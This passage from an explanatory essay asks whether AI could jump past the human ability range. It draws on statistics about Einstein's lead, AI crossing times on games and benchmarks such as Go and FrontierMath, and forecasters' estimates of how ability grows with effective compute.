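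Another commenter replied that a breakthrough takes both high intelligence and a willingness to pursue risky and unfashionable ideas, which today's scientific culture may discourage, so easy discoveries could remain. The original commenter found this hard to believe in a world of 8 billion people. Yudkowsky discusses a similar puzzle in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he notes that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years while annual progress in many fields may be roughly constant. He suspects that social factors lower the average contribution as the number of researchers grows, but mentions that later science may instead be harder. If he is right about social factors, an AI system free of them might find a good deal that people have missed, but if science has become harder, a lead like Einstein's in 1905 would bring an AI system fewer discoveries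 today.

### Originality and choice of problem

Einstein may also have differed from his rivals in something other than general intelligence. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky suggests that equally brilliant people often achieve little because they choose an unimportant problem or the wrong approach, or give up too soon. A commenter replied that Einstein may have avoided these mistakes because of his intelligence. Part of avoiding them is choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing, a skill AI researchers call research taste.

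Einstein's later career suggests that strong reasoning ability doesn't guarantee good research taste. As a young man he worked on observations that physicists couldn't yet explain, such as the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a fluid. In his last decades he mostly sought a classical theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism. Most leading physicists considered this a dead end, and they were right. His ability may have declined with age, but his choice of problem was probably a large part of why he achieved so little in those years.

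If research taste is partly separate from reasoning ability, Einstein may have been slightly ahead of other physicists in reasoning and far ahead in taste. The premise that he had only a slight lead would then be false. An AI system would need a large improvement in taste to repeat his success, not just a small gain in general ability.

### How far ahead the best person should be

The argument from Einstein compares the best person with the next best, and statisticians have studied that gap for over a century. Galton (1902), in *The most suitable proportion between the values of first and second prizes*, asked how to divide a fixed sum between two winners. If each prize is proportional to the winner's lead over the third competitor, the first prize should be about three times the second. Pearson wrote in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that this problem showed how much wider the gaps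 are between extreme individuals than between ordinary ones.

The figures below come from an original calculation that applies the same idea to Einstein, and they are not a published result. Suppose a million people have normally distributed ability. Two neighbours in the middle of the ranking differ by about 2.5 millionths of an SD. The average gap between the best and second best, a quantity whose theory *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) reviews, is

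E[gap] = n ∫ F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − F(z)) dz,

where F(z) is the share of people below z and n is a million. This comes to about 0.2 SD. The best person is therefore somewhat isolated even on an ordinary bell curve.

If output is lognormal, the gap in SDs corresponds to a ratio of outputs. When each SD doubles output, a lead of 0.2 SD means about 15% more output. Under a power law, the chance that the best person produces at least r times as much as the second best is r^(−α), however many people there are. This follows because the logarithm of the ratio has an exponential distribution, a result in *Logarithm of ratios of two order statistics and regularly varying tails* (2019). The average ratio is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1.

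| How output is distributed | Average ratio, best to second | Median ratio | Chance of at least 2 times | Chance of at least 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, each SD doubles output | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Lognormal, each SD multiplies output by 2.4, as for physicists' citations | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 900 |
| Power law (α about 1.66) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 |

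Nobody has measured Einstein's lead, but the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked physicists on a logarithmic scale where each step meant a factor of ten. By the usual account, he put Einstein half a step above Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, or a factor of about three. This is one man's opinion, but it provides a number to use in the calculation.

If Einstein was 0.2 SD more able than the second best physicist and produced three times as much, output would have to rise by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, per SD. The patents of SMPY's participants suggested a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 per SD. So returns to ability would have to become far steeper at the very top, which is roughly what Towards Keeperhood believes.

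Einstein may instead have had an unusually large lead in ability. If he was one SD ahead, output would only have to triple with each SD, which is steeper than the patent estimate but not dramatically so. The chance of a gap that large in any one group of a million people is about 1 in 200. But people discuss Einstein because he stood out. If they could have picked their example from 100 separate fields and generations of that size, the chance that at least one had such a gap would be almost 40%.

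The other possibility is that output has a heavy tail. A threefold lead is over 1,000 times as likely under the power law in the table as under the lognormal where each SD doubles output. If Landau's estimate were right, Einstein's record would therefore be strong evidence against that lognormal. It would be much weaker evidence that output rises steeply with ability, because early success, money and credit for coming first can produce a power law among equally able people. If those factors caused the tail, being slightly more able than the best humans would add little to an AI system's output, unless the system also received the resources and attention that go to early winners.

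## How long AI systems have taken to cross the human range

A jump past the human range also requires speed, which is claim C. Programs have already overtaken the best humans at several tasks, which provides some direct evidence about speed. A task's crossing time is how long AI systems take to go from a stated low point of the human range to above its top. Many tests never compared AI with the best human, so some rows in the table use a lower endpoint.

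| Task | Low point | Date above the best human, or level reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | 1994 (roughly level with the best) | About 38 years |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, by 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| Limit hold 'em poker | Above average, 1997 | 2015 | 18 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, 2018 | About 20 years |
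| Image classification | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Programming contests | Median contestant, February 2022 | September 2025 (one contest) | About 3.5 years |
| Mathematical olympiad | Silver medal, July 2024 | Gold medal, July 2025 | 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 3%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 (human average 60%) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 6 months |
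| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 (no human score) | 14 months |

Most of the older dates come from short histories that AI Impacts published in 2020. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. It dates the end to 2006, when Rybka was rated 2,902 and the highest human rating was 2,851. Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997 doesn't count as the end of the crossing, because a player can win a match against someone with a higher rating.

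The date for Go depends on a similar judgement. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version announced that October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace (2020) reasons in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that the October version was probably better than Ke, as long as the May version could have beaten him in more than 11% of games.

For two of the other games, it is less certain when AI passed the best humans. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes as its end point a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook never beat him. For StarCraft, a strategy video game, Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) uses AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a professional who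 seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series. How AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

The evidence for the starting dates is even weaker. The 800 Elo rating for 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and the StarCraft date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to measure crossing times but largely gave up, partly because developers often test their programs only against experts.

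### The choice of end points

Estimates of how long chess programs took to cross the human range depend heavily on the starting point. AI Impacts' earlier overview gives roughly forty years, because it starts at 1,300 Elo instead of 800. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives 21 years, from 1984, when its rating list begins and the best program was rated 1,631, to 2005. For Go, the overview gives around 25 years to cross most of the range.

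All of these low points are above the level of the weakest ordinary adults, who may not know the rules of chess and would lose to any working program. The range would also be much narrower if it covered only how well people could play after years of training, because an ordinary person might then become a respectable amateur at Go. The similar-brains argument is mainly about this narrower range, since it concerns differences in brains rather than practice.

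Whether AI could jump past the human range depends on how fast it improves from expert level onward, and this progress hasn't always been fast. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems for diagnosing this eye disease started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. At the quiz game Jeopardy!, programs took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, which IBM's Watson did in 2011.

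Chess programs didn't improve much faster after passing the best humans either. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. Programs had taken 14 years to build a lead of 676 points over the highest human rating, which implies odds of about 50 to 1 in the program's favor.

The measured time also depends on what counts as the top of the human range. The poker row ends with Cepheus, a program that nobody can beat over the long run, which is a much higher standard than being better than every human. Ending the row with Polaris, which was already beating a team of professionals around 2007, would cut the 18 years to about ten.

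Image classification has the weakest human baselines. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and a classifier gets five guesses at each label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) sets the untrained human level at a 19% error rate, the median of five people, and the trained level at 5.1%, the error rate of one practised annotator. AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and a Microsoft system passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program made half as many errors.

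Programs that passed either level were still not better than people at recognising objects in general. Barbu (2023) reports that ImageNet has too few hard images, and that people still outperformed object recognisers even though the programs did well on existing datasets.

### AlphaGo

Of the entries in the table, Go comes closest to a jump. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. One neural network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning, and AlphaGo used both to guide its search through possible continuations. The networks had learned first from games between human experts and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. In March 2016 a second version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In January 2017 a third, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

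Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rate these versions at 3,144, 3,739 and 4,858 Elo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The best program gained about 1,700 points in 15 months and went from beating a good professional to winning every game against the best professionals.

The ratings come from games between programs, so they're an uncertain guide to the gap between AlphaGo and people. The 60 wins are direct evidence, but they support a smaller gap. A program that wins 95% of its games has about a 1 in 20 chance of winning 60 in a row. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points, less than half the gap between Master's rating and that of the version that beat Lee. Most people would still consider a 500-point lead far beyond human level.

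DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned without any human games, starting from a single network with random settings. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search, and the search usually found better moves than the network suggested by itself. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages extreme settings. Here z is 1 if the player won the game and −1 if it lost, v is the network's prediction of z, π is the probability that the search gave to each move, and p is the probability that the network gave it. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second as its suggestions come to resemble the results of the search. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network something better to imitate.

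AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours, it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it was using basic ideas of strategy, such as influence and territory. By a rough reading of the published learning curve, its rating rose from about 2,400 at hour 15, the level of a strong amateur, to about 4,000 at hour 40. A player rated 1,600 points above an opponent is expected to win with odds of 10,000 to 1. Silver and colleagues write that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee, which fits that reading. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

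A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players according to *truth from zero* (2017), and beat Master by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero produced its own training games, but it did no AI research. People designed its learning method, and the program couldn't change it. It therefore learned very fast without recursive self-improvement.

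### Hours or decades

AI took more than thirty years to go from beginner to champion at Go, but AlphaGo Zero did it in about 33 hours of training. The thirty years include the time people needed to invent such a method and be able to afford the computers for it, while the 33 hours cover only the training itself.

A jump should be measured by how far the best available system improves, and by this measure AlphaGo Zero's training was less dramatic. Master was already far above human level, so the 40-day run raised the record by only 327 Elo points. The same is true of AlphaZero, a more general version of the program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play within 24 hours. But chess programs had already been superhuman for more than a decade. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then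 the champion program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, a lead of about 100 points.

The first AlphaGo was a bigger advance. On a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the earlier program Crazy Stone has a rating of about 1,900, roughly 1,200 points below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015. Much of that gap came from hardware. That AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics processors, and its rating was only about 2,200 with the least computing power DeepMind tested.

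DeepMind also put far more researchers on the problem than earlier Go projects had. When a company suddenly invests heavily in a small field, it can make years of progress in months. That is harder to repeat for AI as a whole, where spending is already enormous. AlphaGo still didn't arrive far ahead of the long-run trend. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past progress and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by about a year.

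The length of a training run would matter more if a new method's first full run ended far above every existing system. The state of the art would then jump within days, leaving the people supervising the run little time to notice. In Go, however, three published versions of AlphaGo preceded AlphaGo Zero.

### Recent tests

AI has crossed the human range on several newer tests in a few years or less. In February 2022, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median contestant in programming contests on the website Codeforces. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main programming contest for university teams, where the best human team solved 11. But two months earlier, a human had beaten an OpenAI system in a ten-hour programming contest in Tokyo that rewarded finding better and better solutions to a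 single problem.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while students have four and a half hours for each set of three. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35, enough for gold, within the students' time limit, although some students scored higher.

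ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. AI scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, passing the human average of 60%. But at least two people had solved each puzzle, so the best human solvers may still have been ahead. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's model in September under comparable conditions.

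The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, the research organisation Epoch AI replaced the problem set. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the correction of errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys could explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a system that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the problems.

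Few of these tests span the human range. The median Codeforces contestant programs far better than an ordinary adult, and olympiad contestants are also unusually able. An ordinary adult would score zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, and most mathematicians would struggle with problems outside their own fields. The AI that scored 5% in July 2025 may therefore already have been high in the human range, and much of the later rise may have been above it.

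### Percentages and budgets

Percentage scores can make steady progress look sudden. In Rasch's formula, introduced in the section on measured ability, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 2.7. If every problem on a test is equally hard and a system steadily gains half a unit a month, its score takes nine months to rise from 0.01% to 1%, which looks like no progress, and later takes just under a year to rise from 5% to 95%.

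The actual scores are consistent with this. If all the problems on each benchmark were equally hard, the rise on ARC-AGI-2 would correspond to about 5.2 units in nine months and the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 to about 6.6 units in 14 months, or roughly half a unit a month each. The shape of such a curve is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. The number of months is more informative, because a system that improved more slowly would take longer to make the same gains.

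How AI agents compare with people also depends on how much each side may spend. In July 2026 METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The better agents found improvements more cheaply than people at first, but then their progress slowed. People became better value at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The best agents would therefore beat people in a contest with a $1,000 budget but lose with a $10,000 one.

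The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with a different set-up that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Comparing March's 0.5% with the 99.9% would mix progress in models with a change in test conditions.

### Whether AI has a place on the human scale

These crossing times are all for single tasks, while the argument from Einstein is about a more general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) objects that general intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could pass humans. Constructing one would require listing all the kinds of task, weighting each one, and combining the results. A different but equally reasonable set of weights could produce a different ranking of the same systems.

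Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think IQ tests solve the problem, because a language model can score above the human average without having the other abilities that may go with a high score in people. They call AI a "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman skill with mistakes that few humans would make, even within one task. For example, an image classifier may label most pictures correctly and then misread one because of changes that no person would notice. They add that such a failure doesn't prove a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove it in humans.

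If they are right, general ability has no single crossing time. A system might be far better than any physicist at mathematics and worse than a first-year student at running an experiment. Depending on the weight given to each skill, it could fall below, inside or above the range for physicists. Changing the weights could also make the system appear to leap past humans.

Despite this objection, a system that beats every person at every task is above the human range however the tasks are weighted, and one that loses to everyone at every task is below it. The choice of weights matters only in the period between those two points. By that standard, AI has been crossing the human range since at least the 1940s, when electronic computers overtook everyone at arithmetic, and it hasn't finished. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from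 the brain.

The time AI takes to cross the human range in a particular kind of work is still meaningful, but a test of one skill can underestimate it. If scientific output is the product of several abilities, as in Shockley's model, a system's weakest ability can limit its output for years after the system has surpassed every human at the others.

### Whether crossing times have shortened

The table's early rows mostly start with beginners and its late rows with experts or low test scores, so the apparent fall from decades to months may partly reflect different starting points. A fairer comparison starts with an average competitor in both periods. Chess programs had a rating of 1,631 in 1984, slightly above the average player's 1,500, and passed the best humans about 21 years later. In programming contests, AI went from the level of the median contestant to beating the best team in about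 three and a half years, roughly six times as fast as in chess. In poker, the same progress took 10 to 18 years.

Three games and contests are a small sample, and developers did not choose them at random. AI crosses the human range most quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because these are the easiest to train on. In diagnosing eye disease, where the standard is the combined opinion of several experts, AI took much longer to cover a smaller distance within that range. Still, only a very large error in the dates would remove the difference between chess and programming, so crossing times have probably shortened on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

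It is less clear that AI now moves quickly from expert level to far beyond every human. The programming contest has only 12 problems and FrontierMath scores stop at 100%, so neither test can measure a large lead. The most recent gains are also poor evidence about progress without recursive self-improvement, since AI was already contributing substantially to AI research by 2026. Go avoids both problems, because its ratings have no fixed ceiling near human level and people did the research. The best Go program still took only 15 months to go from beating a good professional to winning 60 out of 60 games against the world's best players.

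## Converting more computing power into human standard deviations

How long AI took to cross the human range in the past is weak evidence of how long the next crossing will take, unless we know what produced those times. Some forecasters therefore estimate how many standard deviations of ability AI gains from each tenfold increase in its inputs. Their guesses range from about 1 to about 6, which is consistent with both a jump past the human range and a climb through it that takes years.

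Effective compute is a single measure that combines computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. It counts a better algorithm as the extra compute developers would have needed to get the same performance without it. If a company trains a new model with three times as much compute as its last one, and its new methods need only a fifth as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has risen 15-fold.

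That is roughly the recent annual rate according to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a June 2025 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, a combined 13-fold. METR describes these inputs as educated guesses, partly drawn from other forecasting models, so they only mildly support Greenblatt's figure. METR also expects compute to grow more slowly after 2029.

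The contribution of software is hard to measure because it depends on the direction of the comparison. We can measure how much less compute today's methods need to match an old model, or estimate how much more compute the old methods would need to match today's models. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) argues that the second figure could be much larger, since old methods may scale badly to new abilities or never reach them. It compares this with Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs.

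### Rank and standard deviations

Greenblatt asks what developers could gain from a further tenfold increase in effective compute once AI systems match top humans. Developers could run more copies of a system, run each copy faster or make it more able. He guesses that one feasible mix is three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and also more able. He models the gain in ability in two ways.

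In the rank model, a tenfold increase in computing power improves a system's rank within a profession 20-fold, for example from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. No rank is higher than first, so Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining several Earths. A 20-fold improvement on first place would make a system as good as the best engineer from 20 Earths combined.

The SD model assumes that ability within the profession is normally distributed, and estimates that a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 1.2 SD. Greenblatt warns that 1.2 is less precise than it sounds. He means a bit above 1, with "huge error bars".

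The two models have different tails. In the rank model, each tenfold increase in computing power divides the share of people still ahead of the system by 20, so n increases divide it by 20ⁿ. In the SD model, each tenfold increase raises the system's level z by 1.2. The share of people ahead falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so each increase divides it by a larger factor than the last. The table starts both models at the level of a good expert, 3 SD.

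| Tenfold increases | Share still ahead, rank model | Level in the SD model | Share still ahead, SD model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 740 | 3.0 SD | 1 in 740 |
| 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 4.2 SD | 1 in 75,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 300,000 | 5.4 SD | 1 in 30 million |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 6.6 SD | 1 in 49 billion |
| 4 | 1 in 120 million | 7.8 SD | 1 in 320 trillion |

In a profession of 2 million people, the system overtakes everybody by the second increase in the SD model and by the third in the rank model. A 20-fold improvement in rank raises a system at 3 SD by about 0.8 SD, one at 5 SD by 0.55 SD and one at 10 SD by 0.3 SD. The rank model therefore implies that each further SD takes more computing power than the last.

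Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall, but he suspects that the rank model fits better right around the best humans, because AI systems have generally taken longer to pass through the top of the human range than 1.2 SD per tenfold increase would predict.

Greenblatt thinks the rank model has AI improving too slowly beyond the best humans, and he gives Go as an example. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could build now would have three to eight tenfold increases in effective compute over the first program to beat the best human. In the rank model, it would match the best player from between 8,000 and 26 billion Earths. Greenblatt thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce its equal. But seven or eight tenfold increases would also be enough to match the best player from a billion Earths in the rank model,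 so the example counts clearly against that model only if the true number is six or fewer.

Chess programs gained about as many Elo points a year after passing the best humans as they did before. If chess players' ratings are roughly normally distributed, steady gains in Elo are also steady gains in SDs, which fits the SD model both below and above the best human level.

Greenblatt guesses that human variation reaches its limits at around 7 to 9 SD above the median. If so, no human could match a machine that the SD model places at 11 SD, however many people were born. That score would mean only that the machine has more of whatever makes some people better than others.

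### Four estimates of the slope

The figure of 1.2 SD comes from four comparisons, which disagree.

| Comparison | Gain in ability | Increase in effective compute | SDs per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1.2 SD | 10 to 30 times | about 1 |
| Three successive reasoning models | 1 SD per model | about 10 times per model | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 1.9 SD | 2.7 times | 2 to 4 |
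| Brain size and IQ in humans | 0.3 SD | 1.12 times | 2 to 6 |

OpenAI published the results of its language models GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023) on exams that people also take. On the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4, without image input, at about the 83rd. On a normal curve, those scores are 0.25 SD below the mean and 0.95 SD above it, a gap of 1.2 SD. Greenblatt finds gaps of 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 SD on the two parts of the GRE (an exam for graduate school), and 1.9 SD in advanced school calculus. The five gaps average 1.2 SD. He believes GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

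The estimates from the exams differ almost fourfold, and one exam may have been too easy to show GPT-4's full lead. The people who take these exams also aren't a random sample, so one SD among law-school applicants isn't the same size as one SD among all adults. A more serious problem for the question of a jump is that the models were improving within the ordinary range of candidates, which is weak evidence about progress beyond the best experts.

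The second comparison, closer to the top of the human range, uses OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3, released between September 2024 and April 2025. These models work through a problem at length before answering. They learned to do so through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Greenblatt finds each model was about 1 SD better than the one before, both at Codeforces programming contests and on the AIME, a contest for strong American school mathematicians. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar.

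However, Greenblatt counts only the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Suppose o3 used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on all its earlier training. Then o1 used a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as o3, and o1-preview a hundredth, so total compute only doubled over the two steps while ability rose 2 SD. Measured by total compute, the slope would be nearly 7 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt answers that most of the improvement on contest problems comes from reinforcement learning, and that the earlier models had far too little of it. If so, these models were catching up in a neglected part of their training, and developers can't repeat that with so little extra compute once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget.

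Greenblatt equates AlphaGo Zero's gain between hours 15 and 40 of training with moving from about the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best, or 1.9 SD in a field of 100,000 to a million players. Training for 40 hours instead of 15 takes 2.7 times the compute, which is 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives about 4.5 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

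He lowers this to between 2 and 4, for good reasons. Two moments in one training run aren't a fair substitute for two complete runs with different amounts of compute, because a network that is the wrong size for a short run performs poorly early on. AlphaGo Zero's larger network seems to have needed more compute to make the same progress. He thinks the slope might be closer to 1 without the program's search before each move. Go also gives perfect feedback, and a program can generate as much practice as its developers can pay for.

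The highest estimate is based on the tendency of people with larger brains to do slightly better on IQ tests. Greenblatt assumes that one SD of brain volume is about 12% and corresponds to 0.3 SD of IQ. Multiplying by 1.12 about 20 times gives a factor of ten, so a brain ten times the normal size would be about 20 SD above average in volume and, if the relationship held that far, 6 SD above average in intelligence. Treating brain volume as equivalent to training compute gives 6 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

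The equivalence is doubtful. Developers who make a network ten times larger usually train it on about ten times as much data as well, which takes 100 times the compute. On that comparison the 6 SD are spread over two tenfold increases, and the slope is 3. Larger brains may also have more connections per neuron. If connections grow with the square of volume, the slope is again 3, and if they grow at a rate halfway between volume and its square, it is about 4. (Greenblatt gives 5 for the last case, but his inputs imply 4.)

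The estimate extends a weak correlation far beyond any data. Nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, and in the sample of 46 men that Scott Alexander mentioned, the largest brain was less than one and a half times the volume of the smallest. The correlation also may not be causal. Harmful mutations and ageing can each shrink the brain and lower IQ, so size itself may affect IQ less than the correlation suggests. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because a larger AI model is usually trained on more data, whereas a person with a larger brain doesn't get more years of experience.

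Greenblatt gives most weight to the evidence from language models, and the brain comparison raises his best guess slightly. The guess applies to better algorithms rather than more hardware, and to the period after AI systems can do all AI research. He expects lower returns at present levels of ability. If developers gave up the extra copies and speed to concentrate on ability, he thinks they would gain only slightly more, perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SD.

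### Research taste

Standard deviations matter only for what they add to output. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Kokotajlo, has tried to quantify this for AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from research taste, which it defines to include both choosing experiments and learning from their results. Better taste produces more progress from the same number of experiments.

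The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. For an AI system with effective compute E,

z = a + b log₁₀ E and taste = 3.7^(z/3.1),

where z is the system's level in SDs above the median researcher, a sets its starting point and b is the number of SDs per tenfold increase. Human taste is therefore lognormal in this model. Each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5, slightly less than the 1.6 to 1.9 that SMPY's patents suggested for inventive output.

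Evidence for these numbers is thin. While writing the forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median guess was 6.25 times, with 3.25 times coming from taste alone.

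A later survey of 12 people bears on whether taste improves faster per SD towards the top, as the argument from Einstein requires. The AI Futures Project used the answers to compare the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with the gain per SD between the median and the best. The median ratio was 1.01 if the best researcher is the top person among 1,000, and 0.95 if the top person among 100, so the respondents saw no faster improvement near the top. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, advised taking the results with "a huge grain of salt". Even the best of 1,000 researchers also ranks far below Einstein's position in physics.

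Differences in pay suggest much larger differences in taste, but can greatly exaggerate them. Epoch AI estimates that AI researchers' annual pay ranges from around $50,000 for postdocs to over $30 million for a few stars, a ratio of about 600. It calls the idea that the stars are simply vastly better the "naive explanation." A company that spends billions of dollars on compute could reasonably pay millions for someone who makes its experiments only a little more useful.

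To estimate the slope b, the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures. Its published median settings imply that each doubling of effective compute raises taste by about a quarter of a doubling. With taste growing 1.5-fold per SD, that is about 1.35 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The two estimates aren't fully independent because they rely partly on the same recent history.

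Research taste can't grow exponentially forever. Without a limit, a system 9 SD above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether experiments that good exist. The model therefore includes a ceiling that slows the growth of taste at high levels but makes little difference within the human range. METR's simpler model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. METR acknowledges that, as a result, progress after AI matches the best researchers could be faster than its model predicts.

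AI systems don't yet seem to have much research taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as a coin toss. Experienced researchers would score an estimated 77%. The benchmark measures agreement with a small group of researchers, not whether the preferred proposals would have worked, so it can't place a model on a scale of SDs. But it suggests that AI's research taste may lag years behind its skill at contest mathematics and programming, on which Greenblatt's slope is partly based.

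The forecasters also use gaps between people to define levels above the human range. *AI 2027* defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher. It measures distance in doublings of skill. The survey's figure for taste puts the best researcher at 3.25 times the median, so a gap twice as large makes the system about ten times as good as the best researcher (3.25²). Artificial superintelligence means the same kind of lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task. The later model keeps the factor of two but measures the gap in SDs. If the best person in a field of 2 million is 5 SD above the median, a superintelligence must be 10 SD above that person, or about 15 SD above the median.

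This definition makes "far beyond human" measurable, but the distance depends on how many people are in the comparison. The best of 1,000 researchers is only about 3 SD above the median, so the threshold for that group is 9 SD instead of 15. To limit this problem, the AI Futures Project defines the median professional for its superintelligence milestone as if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job.

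### The pace without feedback

In the full AI Futures Model, better taste speeds up the research that produces the next system. The calculation below leaves out this feedback loop and assumes that human researchers keep increasing effective compute 15-fold a year, or by 1.18 tenfold increases. It is arithmetic from the numbers above, not a published forecast.

| SDs per tenfold increase | SDs gained a year | Time to gain 3 SD | Growth in taste a year |
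|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.6 years | 1.6 times |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 years | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 2.4 | 15 months | 2.7 times |
| 4 | 4.7 | 8 months | 7 times |
| 6 | 7.1 | 5 months | 20 times |

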